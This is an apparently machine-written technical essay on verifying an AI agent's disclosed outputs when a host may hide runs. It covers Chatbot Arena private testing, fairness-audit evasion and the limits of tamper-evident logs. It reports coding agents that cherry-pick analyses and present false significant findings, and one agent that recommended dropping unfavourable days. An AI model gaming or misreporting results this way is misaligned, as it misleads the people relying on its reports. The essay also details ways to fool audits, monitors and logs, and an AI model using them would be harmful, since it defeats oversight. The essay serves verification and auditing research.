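$$\frac{0.99\times 0.818+0.01\times 1}{0.99\times 0.0000366+0.01\times 0.926}\approx 88$$

If the verifier sees a 1% chance that the host made twice as many runs as it disclosed, the odds fall from 22,000 to 1 to 88 to 1. A 10% chance would reduce them to 9 to 1. More passes from the same host would not help much, because the odds cannot rise much above 100 to 1 while the 1% suspicion remains. Even these odds favor the host too much, because the calculation treats hidden runs as equally likely for safe and unsafe agents, and a host with an unsafe agent has more reason to make them.

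### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over this kind of selection concerns models rather than agents. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, now called Arena, uses the votes to score each model with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from pairwise results. If one model leads another by 100 points, users are expected to prefer it about 64% of the time. Developers and journalists follow the ranking closely.

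In April 2025, Singh and colleagues reported that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site under code names and could then choose which versions' scores to publish. The scores were as genuine as any others there, since they came from real users' votes.

To count the private versions, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 on the main leaderboard to Meta, all in the run-up to its release of Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Amazon had 7, while xAI and the start-up Reka had one each. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that the provider with 27 variants publicly released one, which ranked second.

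The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They had no access to the private variants' scores, so their count shows that Meta had 27 chances to pick a winner, but not that Meta picked by score or how much it gained.

To estimate the possible gain, they simulated a family of model variants whose scores varied around an average of 1,200 and recorded the highest score among those tested. According to the summary of their results, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but the main text and appendix give a gain of about 50 points for twenty variants. These figures imply very different spreads between variants. By the formula for the expected maximum, a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from twenty requires about 27. A second simulation showed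 that a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one if its developer tested many variants and the rival developer submitted only one.

The researchers also ran two live experiments. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

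Private testing also benefited companies by giving them the prompts that users sent to their models. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also trained three copies of a model on different amounts of Arena data. The copy trained on the most data beat a Llama model in 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, against 23.5% for the copy trained on none, but it did slightly worse on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The advantage from this data is separate from selection, because training on it changes the model itself.

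Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

### Arena's reply and its rules in 2026

Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it, subject to capacity. It had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025. Arena said the 100-point figure resulted from the spread the researchers had chosen for their simulation and was not based on data from the site. It estimated that a company that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It attributed the gap between the identical models to statistical noise.

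The noise explanation is sound, but noise is exactly what a company exploits when it submits the same model twice and keeps the better score. The disagreement over the size of the gain is also narrower than it looks. Singh and colleagues calculate that 3,000 votes leave a standard deviation of 6.3 points in a model's score. For 50 identical variants, they estimate the gain as

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}=6.3\times 2.8\approx 18$$

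This approximation runs high. The exact multiplier for 50 is 2.25, which gives 14 points, not far from Arena's 11.

Larger gains require variants that differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in an example from Singh and colleagues, the best of 50 would score about 47 points above the average variant. Roughly 43 of those points would reflect a better model, and the other 4 would be luck, which more votes would remove.

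Arena has a good case that a released model's score, after enough new votes, is a fair measure of that model. Singh and colleagues also have a good case, because a company that can try 27 variants will tend to rank higher than an equally capable company that tries one. This does little harm to a reader who uses the ranking to choose a model, but it could mislead someone comparing companies' typical work by dozens of points.

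Arena has kept private testing. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets companies test several variants before release, and Arena shares the results with them privately. A company may withdraw an unreleased model during the test, but once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop, and it publishes the score. The version in force in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

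If a company tested a model privately before releasing it, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes are a good way to correct for luck, but the old votes may still count toward the score. If Arena pools the two, 3,000 new votes would only halve an 11-point bias from the first 3,000. The policy does not require anyone to publish how many variants a company tried.

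### Selection without intent to deceive

A host can mislead people without meaning to if its agent tries many things and reports the one that looks best. The clearest evidence comes from coding agents that analyse data. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave these agents data from an imaginary trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each of which was measured twice. The researchers asked the agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, participants and statistical controls.

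Researchers usually call a finding significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong when there is no real effect, so an analysis fixed in advance should give a false positive about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant finding in 54% of the simulated trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

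The formula for favourable results explains much of this. If each of 18 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^{18}$, or 60%. An agent would need about 77 independent tests to reach 98%. Agents can easily run that many by trying different subgroups and controls. All but Luna reported typically running more than 300 tests when they found something significant, though many of those tests overlapped.

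Each of the chosen analyses was sound on its own. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's analyses on new data with no real effect, they gave false positives 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about the expected rate. The errors came almost entirely from choosing which analysis to report.

To measure how strongly an agent's choice depended on the result, the researchers reran Luna on random portions of the data. They compared how often it chose the same analysis when that analysis looked at least as favourable as in the original run with how often it chose it overall. The ratio, called the selection multiplier $\lambda$, gives a corrected p-value:

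$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\lambda\,p_{\text{reported}}$$

In the simulated trials, the median multiplier was 19, so a reported p-value of 0.01 would typically become 0.19. A test based on this correction reduced Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%.

An agent can select in this way even when it writes in its notes that it won't. In another experiment, Luna received a prompt in the voice of a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, requesting its most compelling finding on immigration and public support for welfare. Luna estimated the effect on six measures of support and led with one because "it has the clearest negative estimate", although a negative estimate is presumably the opposite of what a pro-immigration organisation would want. Luna had described the extra tests in its notes as a breadth check that would not determine the result. The selection multiplier was 2.42, which raised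 the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. The p-value therefore stayed below 0.05, and selection had only made the finding look stronger than it was.

Some agents disclose their searches, but often where readers won't notice. Sol, Sonnet and Opus nearly always adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they had run, and the fourth agent sometimes did. But the adjusted figure appeared in the opening of only 7% to 25% of the reports with significant findings, depending on the agent. When asked for the most statistically compelling result in data from a well-known minimum wage study, however, Sonnet declined to lead with one, saying it had looked at about 30, and its multiplier was almost exactly 1.

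Miao and colleagues gave AI agents opposing opinions on four disputed questions, including whether immigration weakens support for welfare, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The two sides' results were almost the same after the first round, but they diverged in later rounds and diverged further when the agents chose what to report. Of the 160 reports, 86% passed a methodological review by another AI model. In a sample of 40, 78% won approval from a majority of human experts. Reviewers were unlikely to spot the selection because they saw a summary of one reasonable analysis and not the other 99.

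That experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration part and got similar results with the same model, but the effect of assigned beliefs disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Newer models may be harder to steer in that way, but GPT-6-Luna is also the agent that found a significant result in 98% of trials where no effect existed.

Asking agents directly to select favorable results has had mixed effects. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told two agents to pick, from several defensible approaches, the result closest to a hypothesis. The estimates hardly moved, but one agent, Claude Code, changed its overall verdict. In some runs it did this by relaxing its own standard for what counted as support, so the selection was in how it interpreted the estimates.

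People also ask agents to select favourable results in ordinary work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare versions of a product. Some users asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, or a valid reason to exclude an inconvenient date. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing the unfavourable days. Analysts' limited time used to restrict such searches, but the agent removed that limit. The team now audits completed sessions for such searches.

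In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), 7 of 11 people expected a research agent to manipulate or cherry-pick its results, but the researchers checked the code and raw model calls from two projects and found no sign of it. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents cherry-pick, but they show that it is not inevitable.

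The main lesson of these experiments for a verifier is that selection can happen inside a single run. A host could run an agent once, publish its final report with a valid proof and truthfully say that it discarded no runs. If the agent tried a hundred analyses during that run and reported one, the verifier could find the other ninety-nine only in the execution trace, and only if the host disclosed it.

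### When choosing the best run is legitimate

Picking the best of several runs is a normal way to build a product. A coding agent might write ten solutions to a problem, test them all and deliver one that works. If each attempt independently succeeds 30% of the time and the tests reliably identify working solutions, the user gets a working solution $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 97%, of the time. The host can accurately advertise 97% for this product, but the same advertisement is badly misleading if the product makes only one attempt, because customers will then get a working solution 30% of the time.

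The product must also choose with the same information that the host used in its evaluation. If the host uses an answer key to pick the best of ten answers, it measures performance that customers cannot get, because their questions have no answer key. A product that makes ten attempts and picks one at random is no better than one that makes a single attempt.

Selection during development is legitimate for similar reasons. Singh and colleagues note that developers often finish with several candidate models, each better at different tasks, and must choose between them. A developer can search as widely as it likes and then test the chosen model once on new tasks. Luck in the earlier tests will not inflate the new score, as long as the developer reports that score whatever it is.

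The remaining option is to disclose the number of runs, $N$, along with the result. If a host reports that its agent solved 97% of tasks in at least one of ten attempts, a reader can infer a success rate of about 30% per attempt, assuming the tasks are about equally hard. If the host reports the best of ten scores, the reader can estimate the average score by subtracting 1.5 standard deviations. But both corrections require the true number of runs, and a host that didn't register its runs in advance can make a thousand and report only ten.

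## Can an outsider detect selection from the outputs disclosed?

A verifier who doesn't know how many runs a host made can sometimes detect careless selection from the disclosed outputs alone. If they look unlike an ordinary sample of the agent's work, the host has probably selected them. But a careful host can choose outputs that suit it and also look ordinary, and the verifier then needs other evidence to detect the selection.

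Most research on this question is about simpler systems than agents, such as models that decide who gets a loan, so its results apply only partly to agents.

### Samples chosen to look random

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) studies a decision-maker that discriminates and wants to hide it. The decision-maker publishes some of its past decisions, all of them real, as evidence of fairness. Outsiders check these for demographic parity by comparing two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

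A crude way to pass this check is to pick which decisions to disclose at random within each group until the approval rates match. But if a lender drops many rejected applicants from one group, the applicants left in that group will have unusually high incomes, and someone who knows the population's incomes may notice.

Stealthily biased sampling avoids this problem by looking for the fair-looking sample that is closest to a random one:

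$$\min_{\mu}\; W(\mu,\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu\in P(k)$$

Here $\nu$ gives every decision the same chance of publication, and $\mu$ gives the chances the decision-maker chooses. The condition $\mu\in P(k)$ means that the expected number of published decisions for each combination of group and outcome equals a target $k$, which the decision-maker sets so that the approval rates match. The Wasserstein distance $W$ measures how far probability must move between people, measured by features such as income, to turn one distribution into the other. In practice, a lender that leaves out one applicant tries to include a similar one. Standard software solved the problem in a few seconds for a few thousand decisions.

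Fukuchi and colleagues also proved a limit on detection. Suppose a detector is equally likely to receive a biased sample or a random one and has to guess which it is. Blind guessing is right half the time. The theorem caps how much better a detector can do if they know the true distribution and use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The cap is a multiple of the Wasserstein distance plus a term that vanishes as the sample grows, so minimising the distance also minimises the cap. But the multiple rises with the sample size, and the theorem does not cover other tests, so a larger sample or a better test might still expose the decision-maker.

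In a simulated example, applicants' incomes ranged evenly from 0 to 1. The lender approved members of one group with incomes above 0.3 and members of the other with incomes above 0.5, so the approval rates were 70% and 50%. It published 200 of its 1,000 decisions, aiming for 60% approval in both groups, and the gap in approval rates was less than 10 percentage points in the published sample, down from 20. The detector had the incomes and groups of 200 other applicants but not the decisions about them. Over 100 repetitions, the detector's test flagged the published samples about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag honest samples by mistake.

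With a fixed decision rule, 60% was the only approval rate this lender could safely target. When Fukuchi and colleagues made its decisions partly random, it could safely target any rate between 25% and 95%. Under a fixed rule, income and group determine the decision, so the lender can change the approval rates only by changing who appears in the sample. When decisions are partly random, two applicants with the same income and group can receive different decisions, and the lender can choose which one to publish.

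The host of an agent has even more freedom to select outputs, because it can run the agent repeatedly on the same input. Suppose an agent approves each applicant from one group with 50% probability and each applicant from the other with 70% probability. If the host runs the agent twice for everyone in the first group, 75% will get at least one approval, which is enough for the host to publish a 70% approval rate for both groups. Since every applicant appears in the record, their incomes match the population's exactly, and a test of the inputs would not detect the selection.

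Fukuchi and colleagues also tried the method on real data. COMPAS is software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and the news organisation ProPublica had found that it tended to give black defendants higher scores than white ones. In the experiment, an owner publishes 2,000 of 4,000 COMPAS records from Florida, and a detector compares them with another 1,278. The published sample showed a much smaller racial gap, and with a suitable target it was no further from the detector's records than a random sample would have been. The results were similar for 2,000 of 20,000 decisions by a model that predicted people's incomes from census data. In both cases the detector measured only the Wasserstein distance and ran no statistical test, because the researchers considered the available tests too weak for data with many features.

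A better-equipped detector leaves less room for selection. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) gave a supervisor the full dataset and seven statistical tests. They measured disparate impact, which is the lower of two groups' rates of favourable decisions divided by the higher. Regulators often require it to be at least 0.8. The table shows the highest disparate impact that samples reached without failing any test, using the methods that only reweight genuine records.

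| Dataset | True value | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With 10% samples, the dishonest party could pass the 0.8 threshold on three of the seven datasets. Two were already fairly close to it. The third, on bank fraud, had only about 1% positive outcomes, so a few changes were enough. Doubling the sample size helped the supervisor on nearly every dataset. Lafargue and colleagues recommend using large samples, running several different tests and not letting the audited company choose the sample.

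The supervisor has the full dataset and can measure fairness on all of it. The verifier of an agent usually doesn't have every run and has to guess from a sample whether the host left some out.

### Cherry-picked explanations

When a model rejects a loan application, the lender may owe the applicant an explanation. A common form is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the application that would have led to approval. There are usually many such changes, so the lender can choose which one to mention.

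Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a woman who is refused a loan. The lender tells her that she would have been accepted if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. This is true, but she would also have been accepted if she had been a man. The lender had said it prefers explanations with fewer changes, so it should have given her the explanation about gender.

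Their definition starts from the set of explanations $\mathcal{E}(x)$ that the lender's models and methods can produce for an applicant $x$. A stated criterion, such as the number of changes, ranks the set from best to worst, with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation $e$ is cherry-picked if it is not at the top:

$$\operatorname{rank}_x(e)>1$$

The definition suits counterfactual explanations because they are supposed to describe the smallest change that would have changed the outcome, but it suits agents less well. A host that promises to show its agent's most profitable run, and does so, has not cherry-picked by this definition, yet investors who take that run as typical will be badly misled. To support a claim about typical performance, an honest host would disclose every run or a random sample. Many hosts also state no criterion and call the outputs "examples", so there is no ranking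 to violate.

### Choosing the criterion afterwards

A host that does state a criterion can choose that criterion after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues illustrate this with a model that denies a loan to a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model would have approved the loan if she had been a man earning €28,000, or if she had been 31, with a permanent job and an income of €26,000.

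The explanation that mentions gender changes two features and the other changes three, so a lender that chooses the explanation with the fewest changes has to reveal the discrimination. The lender can instead choose the one with the smallest total distance between the real and the hypothetical applicant, with each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The explanation without gender then has the slightly smaller distance, 1.025 against 1.044. Both criteria are standard in the field, and an auditor who sees only the stated one has no reason to object. Hinns and colleagues call this concealment "omittance".

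This trick works equally well for agents. A host with twenty trading accounts can rank them by total return, risk-adjusted return, share of profitable trades or worst monthly loss, and different accounts may come first on different measures. If the host prefers a particular account for some other reason, it can look for a measure that puts that account first and claim to have used that measure all along.

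### What auditors can find with different levels of access

Hinns and colleagues tested detection at three levels of access. An auditor at the highest level has the lender's code, model, random seeds and stated criterion, and can rerun everything. The simulated lender used DiCE, which generates counterfactual explanations partly at random, with ten seeds for each case. The lender secretly avoided explanations that involved sex, relationship or marital status.

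When the lender's stated criterion was distance, the auditor found explanations that were not top-ranked among the first ten cases. When the criterion was the number of changes, the auditor found no discrepancy in the same ten cases, because many explanations tied for first place. The lender had passed over a better explanation in 8 of the first 100 cases. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random cases has a 43% chance of finding no such case, and needs to check about 36 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

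Even this auditor can rerun only what the lender declares. If the lender tried a thousand seeds and declared ten, rerunning those ten will reproduce the declared results without revealing the other 990. An outsider checking an AI agent has the same problem when the host reveals only the seeds of its published runs.

At the middle level, the auditor lacks some of the details, such as the seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared an ordinary search for explanations with one that avoided sensitive features, using 100 pairs of runs with matching seeds and 500 cases per run. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted search gave better explanations, meaning ones with fewer changes on average. This can happen because the search tool, DiCE, stops at the first explanation that works, and ruling out some features can lead it to a simpler one. An auditor therefore cannot treat a good average score as a sign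 that the lender withheld nothing.

An auditor of agents faces a similar difficulty. Results vary from run to run, so a selected set can fall well within the range of honest sets. But the figure of 25 in 100 depends on how DiCE searches, so it is a poor guide to how often selection would go unnoticed with an agent. Selection is much easier to detect if a host publishes twenty wins in a row from an agent that usually wins half the time, at least for a verifier who knows the usual rate.

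At the lowest level, the auditor sees only the explanations. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable here if there are no restrictions on the models, methods and criteria the lender might have used. The lender could then have produced any conceivable explanation. To clear the lender, the auditor would have to show that none of these ranks above the disclosed one, and no procedure can do this without a fixed criterion.

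The assumption is extreme, and output proofs remove part of it for agents. A verifier with a valid proof knows which model and tools produced the output, so the host cannot invent a different agent to explain it. The proposition therefore does not show that a host's selection among a declared agent's outputs is always undetectable. But the verifier still does not know how many times the agent ran or how the host chose among the runs, and selection depends on both staying unknown.

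Hinns and colleagues also show that restrictions on the model can expose a false report. Suppose a lender claims to use a simple linear model, but its explanations imply that the model approves one gender at incomes above €50,000 and the other below. No such model can do that, so the claim must be false. An agent's host that only chose among genuine outputs would not create this kind of inconsistency.

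### Evidence from outside the disclosed outputs

The verifier's most direct solution is to collect new outputs. Suppose a host has published twenty passes on a safety check, and the verifier gives the agent twenty new tasks of the same kind. An agent with a true pass rate of 60% would pass about twelve, and would have only a 0.4% chance of passing eighteen or more. A poor result doesn't prove that the host selected its examples, since the new tasks may be harder, but the verifier no longer has to rely on those examples. Output proofs help by showing that the published and new outputs came from the same declared agent. The method is less practical when each result takes a long time, as with a three-month trading record.

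People who receive outputs from the same host can also compare them. If a host sends half its subscribers a recommendation to buy and the other half a recommendation to sell, each subscriber sees a consistent adviser, but two who talk to each other may discover the contradiction. Comparing outputs doesn't reveal those that the host sent to nobody.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooling also improves statistical estimates. In its simulation, 20 auditors each asked a language model to classify online comments as toxic or not, and measured how differently it treated two religious groups. When the auditors held very different collections of comments, the middle 90% of their separate estimates spanned 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, which made them almost useless. Adding up all the auditors' counts gave the same estimate as one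 auditor with all the comments would have got.

Some participants in a pool may secretly work for the host. In the simulation, adding two dishonest auditors who reported invented counts to the 20 honest ones was enough to make an unfair model look fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore had auditors report in rounds, with a fixed number of questions each time, and gave less weight to anyone whose new reports didn't fit their earlier ones. With this defence, no very unfair or moderately unfair model passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. If recipients of agent outputs shared the outputs and their proofs instead of counts, a dishonest participant could not invent results but could still leave some out.

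A verifier may also know from another source roughly what the full set of outputs should look like. This helps little if the host knows it too. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that a company that knows what an auditor expects can always find answers that meet those expectations and look fair. An auditor with a private set of correctly labelled cases does better, because too many wrong answers will reveal that the company has altered its answers.

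Private knowledge has limits as well. In experiments with US employment data and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases, the unfairness a company could hide fell to zero in only one of four set-ups, where the task was to recognise whether a person was smiling. That task is easy, so the auditor could treat even a few wrong answers as suspicious.

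Finally, a former employee, a leak or a customer who kept a copy may reveal a withheld result. Hinns and colleagues point out that one better explanation is enough to prove cherry-picking, while ruling it out could require checking every possible explanation. Similarly, one proved agent output that is missing from a record the host claimed was complete shows that the record is incomplete. But the host must have made a claim that the output contradicts, and an extra result does not contradict a promise of "examples".

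### When the host recognises the tester

New samples are useful only if the host treats the verifier like anyone else. Reuters reported on 31 December 2025 that Meta had influenced the results of such a test. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams, according to internal documents described in Carrier Management's version of the report (2025). Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find fraudulent advertisements. They then ran those searches repeatedly and removed the scams they found, according to Communicate, which also covered the report. A former Meta fraud investigator called this "regulatory theatre". Meta rejected this and said that the removals were genuine enforcement.

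The case shows how a company can improve its result on a test without fixing the wider problem. Although the library is not an AI agent, an agent's host could do something similar by sending the best of ten replies to anyone it suspects is an auditor and the first reply to everyone else. Each reply would carry a valid proof that the same agent produced it.

Auditors can respond by making their tests look like ordinary use. Biswas and colleagues assume that their auditors' questions look ordinary because they come from sources such as real patients and job applicants. Regulators often cannot rely on this because, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note, current practice requires them to announce audits in advance.

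*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for announced audits. The company first answers a large set of candidate questions and commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves a random subset of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides from a database's owner which entries are being fetched. The auditor also includes some check questions whose true answers it already knows, for example from using the company's public service.

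If the auditor hides which questions count, a dishonest company must change many more answers. A company that knows which 400 questions count, split equally between two groups, can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. In a test based on the COMPAS data, the auditor used 1,389 of 2,778 candidate questions. Godinot and colleagues calculated that a company hiding half of its racial disparity would need to change 39 answers if it knew the selection and 156 if it did not. With 50 check questions, hiding the selection raised the chance of catching the company from 68% to 90%. The method did much worse on hate-speech data in which the smaller group made up 8% of the questions, raising the chance from 1.5% to 2.8%.

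The method would need changes before it could work for agents. It assumes that the model has one true answer to each question, and treats a different answer to a check question as evidence of tampering. But an agent may give different answers to the same question without any tampering. Its host could also run every candidate question ten times and commit to the answers it liked best. This would take ten times as much computation as an honest audit, but hiding the auditor's selection of questions would not prevent it.

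The host can also wait until the audit is over. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that afterwards switches to a different model, one that gives the same answers to the audited cases but may answer all others differently. If $M$ is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap between two groups, $B$ is the number of cases the auditor can check and $s$ is the size of the larger group, the company can always widen the gap by at least

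$$\frac{M-B}{s}$$

as long as $M$ is larger than $B$. For example, suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people and the audited model approves half of each. Reversing 1,000 of these decisions would widen the gap, so even after an audit of 200 well-chosen cases, the company could open a gap of 80 percentage points. The bound assumes a model flexible enough to give any combination of answers, and the ordinary models that Verma and colleagues tested allowed less manipulation.

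Output proofs would expose this switch if customers received them after the audit, because the proofs would identify a different model, but they would miss a host that kept the same agent and stopped re-running it for better answers once the auditors had left. A verifier can catch this only by continuing to test the agent as a customer whom the host doesn't recognise as a verifier.

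## Why does a tamper-evident log not show that nothing was left out?

A verifier who can't tell from the disclosed outputs whether the host selected them can ask for the host's log of everything the agent did. The host may offer a tamper-evident log, which uses cryptography to expose later changes to its entries. But the host can hide a run without changing any entries, by leaving it out of the log from the start.

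### Signatures and hash chains

The simplest protection is a digital signature on each entry, which an intruder without the signing key cannot forge. But the host usually holds the key, so it can rewrite an entry and sign it again, or delete the entry along with its signature.

A hash chain ties the entries together. The hash of each entry depends on its own content and on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,e_i)$$

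where $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. If somebody alters entry 50, its hash changes and no longer fits the hash of entry 51. Swapping two entries or deleting one from the middle also breaks the chain.

A host that controls the whole log can repair the break by recomputing every hash from entry 50 onwards. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, notes this weakness in the system's own log. An outsider can detect such a rewrite by keeping a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries it covers. If the host then changes any of those entries, the recomputed hash will not match the outsider's copy.

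Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed only changes to the final entry, because no later entry contains that entry's hash. The simulated attacker evidently did not recompute the later hashes, since a chain with no outside checkpoint cannot expose an attacker who does.

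### Merkle trees and transparency logs

To check a hash chain between two checkpoints, an auditor has to read every entry between them. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The host hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root.

Suppose that a log has seven entries and the host wants to prove that entry 4 is among them, as in an example from Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. It supplies the hash of entry 3 ($h_3$), the combined hash of the first two entries ($h_{12}$) and the combined hash of the last three ($h_{567}$). The verifier computes $h_4$ from entry 4 and checks that

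$$H\big(H(h_{12}\,\|\,H(h_3\,\|\,h_4))\,\|\,h_{567}\big)$$

equals the root. The host can also prove that it has only added entries since an earlier checkpoint. When the log had four entries, its root was $h_{1234}$, and with seven it is $H(h_{1234}\,\|\,h_{567})$. A verifier who kept the old root needs only $h_{567}$ to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, cut the size of a proof that one event is present from 800 megabytes with a hash chain to 3 kilobytes with a tree.

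A transparency log is a Merkle tree that anyone can inspect. The best-known logs list the certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached the real website. Laurie and colleagues explain that a log returns a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate, and that anyone with the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

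Browsers can refuse certificates that are not in a log, which gives issuers a strong reason to log every certificate, since one that browsers refuse is useless. A host has no such reason to log an agent's run that it plans to discard, because it doesn't need anyone to accept that run.

The operator of a transparency log can also show different versions to different people. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this defeats their auditing methods and that users must therefore trust each log. But the deception is hard to keep up. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that readers remember the last root they saw and require every later version to extend it, so the operator must keep the versions separate forever. If two readers compare signed roots for the same number of entries, they will find the mismatch, and the operator can hardly deny having signed both.

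The table shows what each method exposes when the host keeps the log and holds the signing key.

| What the host does | Signed entries | Hash chain, no outside checkpoint | Chain or tree with an outside checkpoint | Public log whose readers compare roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alters, reorders or deletes old entries | Not exposed | Exposed only if the host doesn't recompute the chain | Exposed if the checkpoint covers them | Exposed if a published root covers them |
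| Shows people different versions | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed if they compare checkpoints | Exposed |
| Cuts off entries newer than any checkpoint | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Never logs an event | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

### Entries cut off and events never logged

A host can cut off the newest entries because the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026), a study of records of agents' permissions, tested this on a log of 600 entries. A local check could not detect a cut to 550 entries or to 350. A checkpoint taken at 400 entries and held elsewhere exposed the cut to 350, but not the cut to 550.

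More frequent checkpoints narrow this gap at little cost. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing a checkpoint on a low-cost blockchain after every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. Publishing one after every ten events would cost about $23.

No number of checkpoints will reveal an event that the host never logged. Theodoro (2026) writes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that "a line never written leaves no gap in a chain". If eight of an agent's twenty runs recommend buying, the host can log only those eight, number them 1 to 8, sign and chain them, and publish a checkpoint after each. Every check will pass because the log contains eight unaltered entries in their original order.

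Designers of secure logs have usually set the problem of omitted entries aside. Bindschaedler and colleagues, for example, state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, protected the entries that a machine made before an attacker took it over. If the host is the suspect, it may have been untrustworthy from the start, leaving no earlier entries to protect. Crosby and Wallach did not trust the party that keeps the log, but their design relies on separate clients to submit events and demand proof that the log contains them. Their guarantee covers an event "once correctly inserted". An agent's host often both produces the events and keeps the log, so no separate client demands that proof.

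Entries can also go missing without dishonesty. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) mentions that OPA, a widely used permission-checking program, discards its oldest unsent log entries when its buffer is full.

Numbering events can reveal that one is missing, but only if someone other than the host assigns the numbers. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders at points such as the agent's calls to models and tools, each of which numbers whatever passes through it. Deleting an entry then leaves a gap in the numbering, but an action that bypasses the recorders never gets a number, so its omission leaves no gap. In simulations by Theodoro, a 95% interval based on a gateway's numbering contained the true number of actions 94.4% of the time when entries went missing at random, but only 0.2% of the time when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway.

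### Two worlds with the same records

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that the audited party's own records cannot rule out omissions. They consider claims such as "a person approved every email the agent sent in March". Before anyone looks at the evidence, the claim must specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that will settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. There are three possible verdicts:

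- Supported: the evidence shows that the records cover every action within the claim and that each action complied with the policy.
- Contradicted: the records establish at least one violation.
- Undecidable: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.
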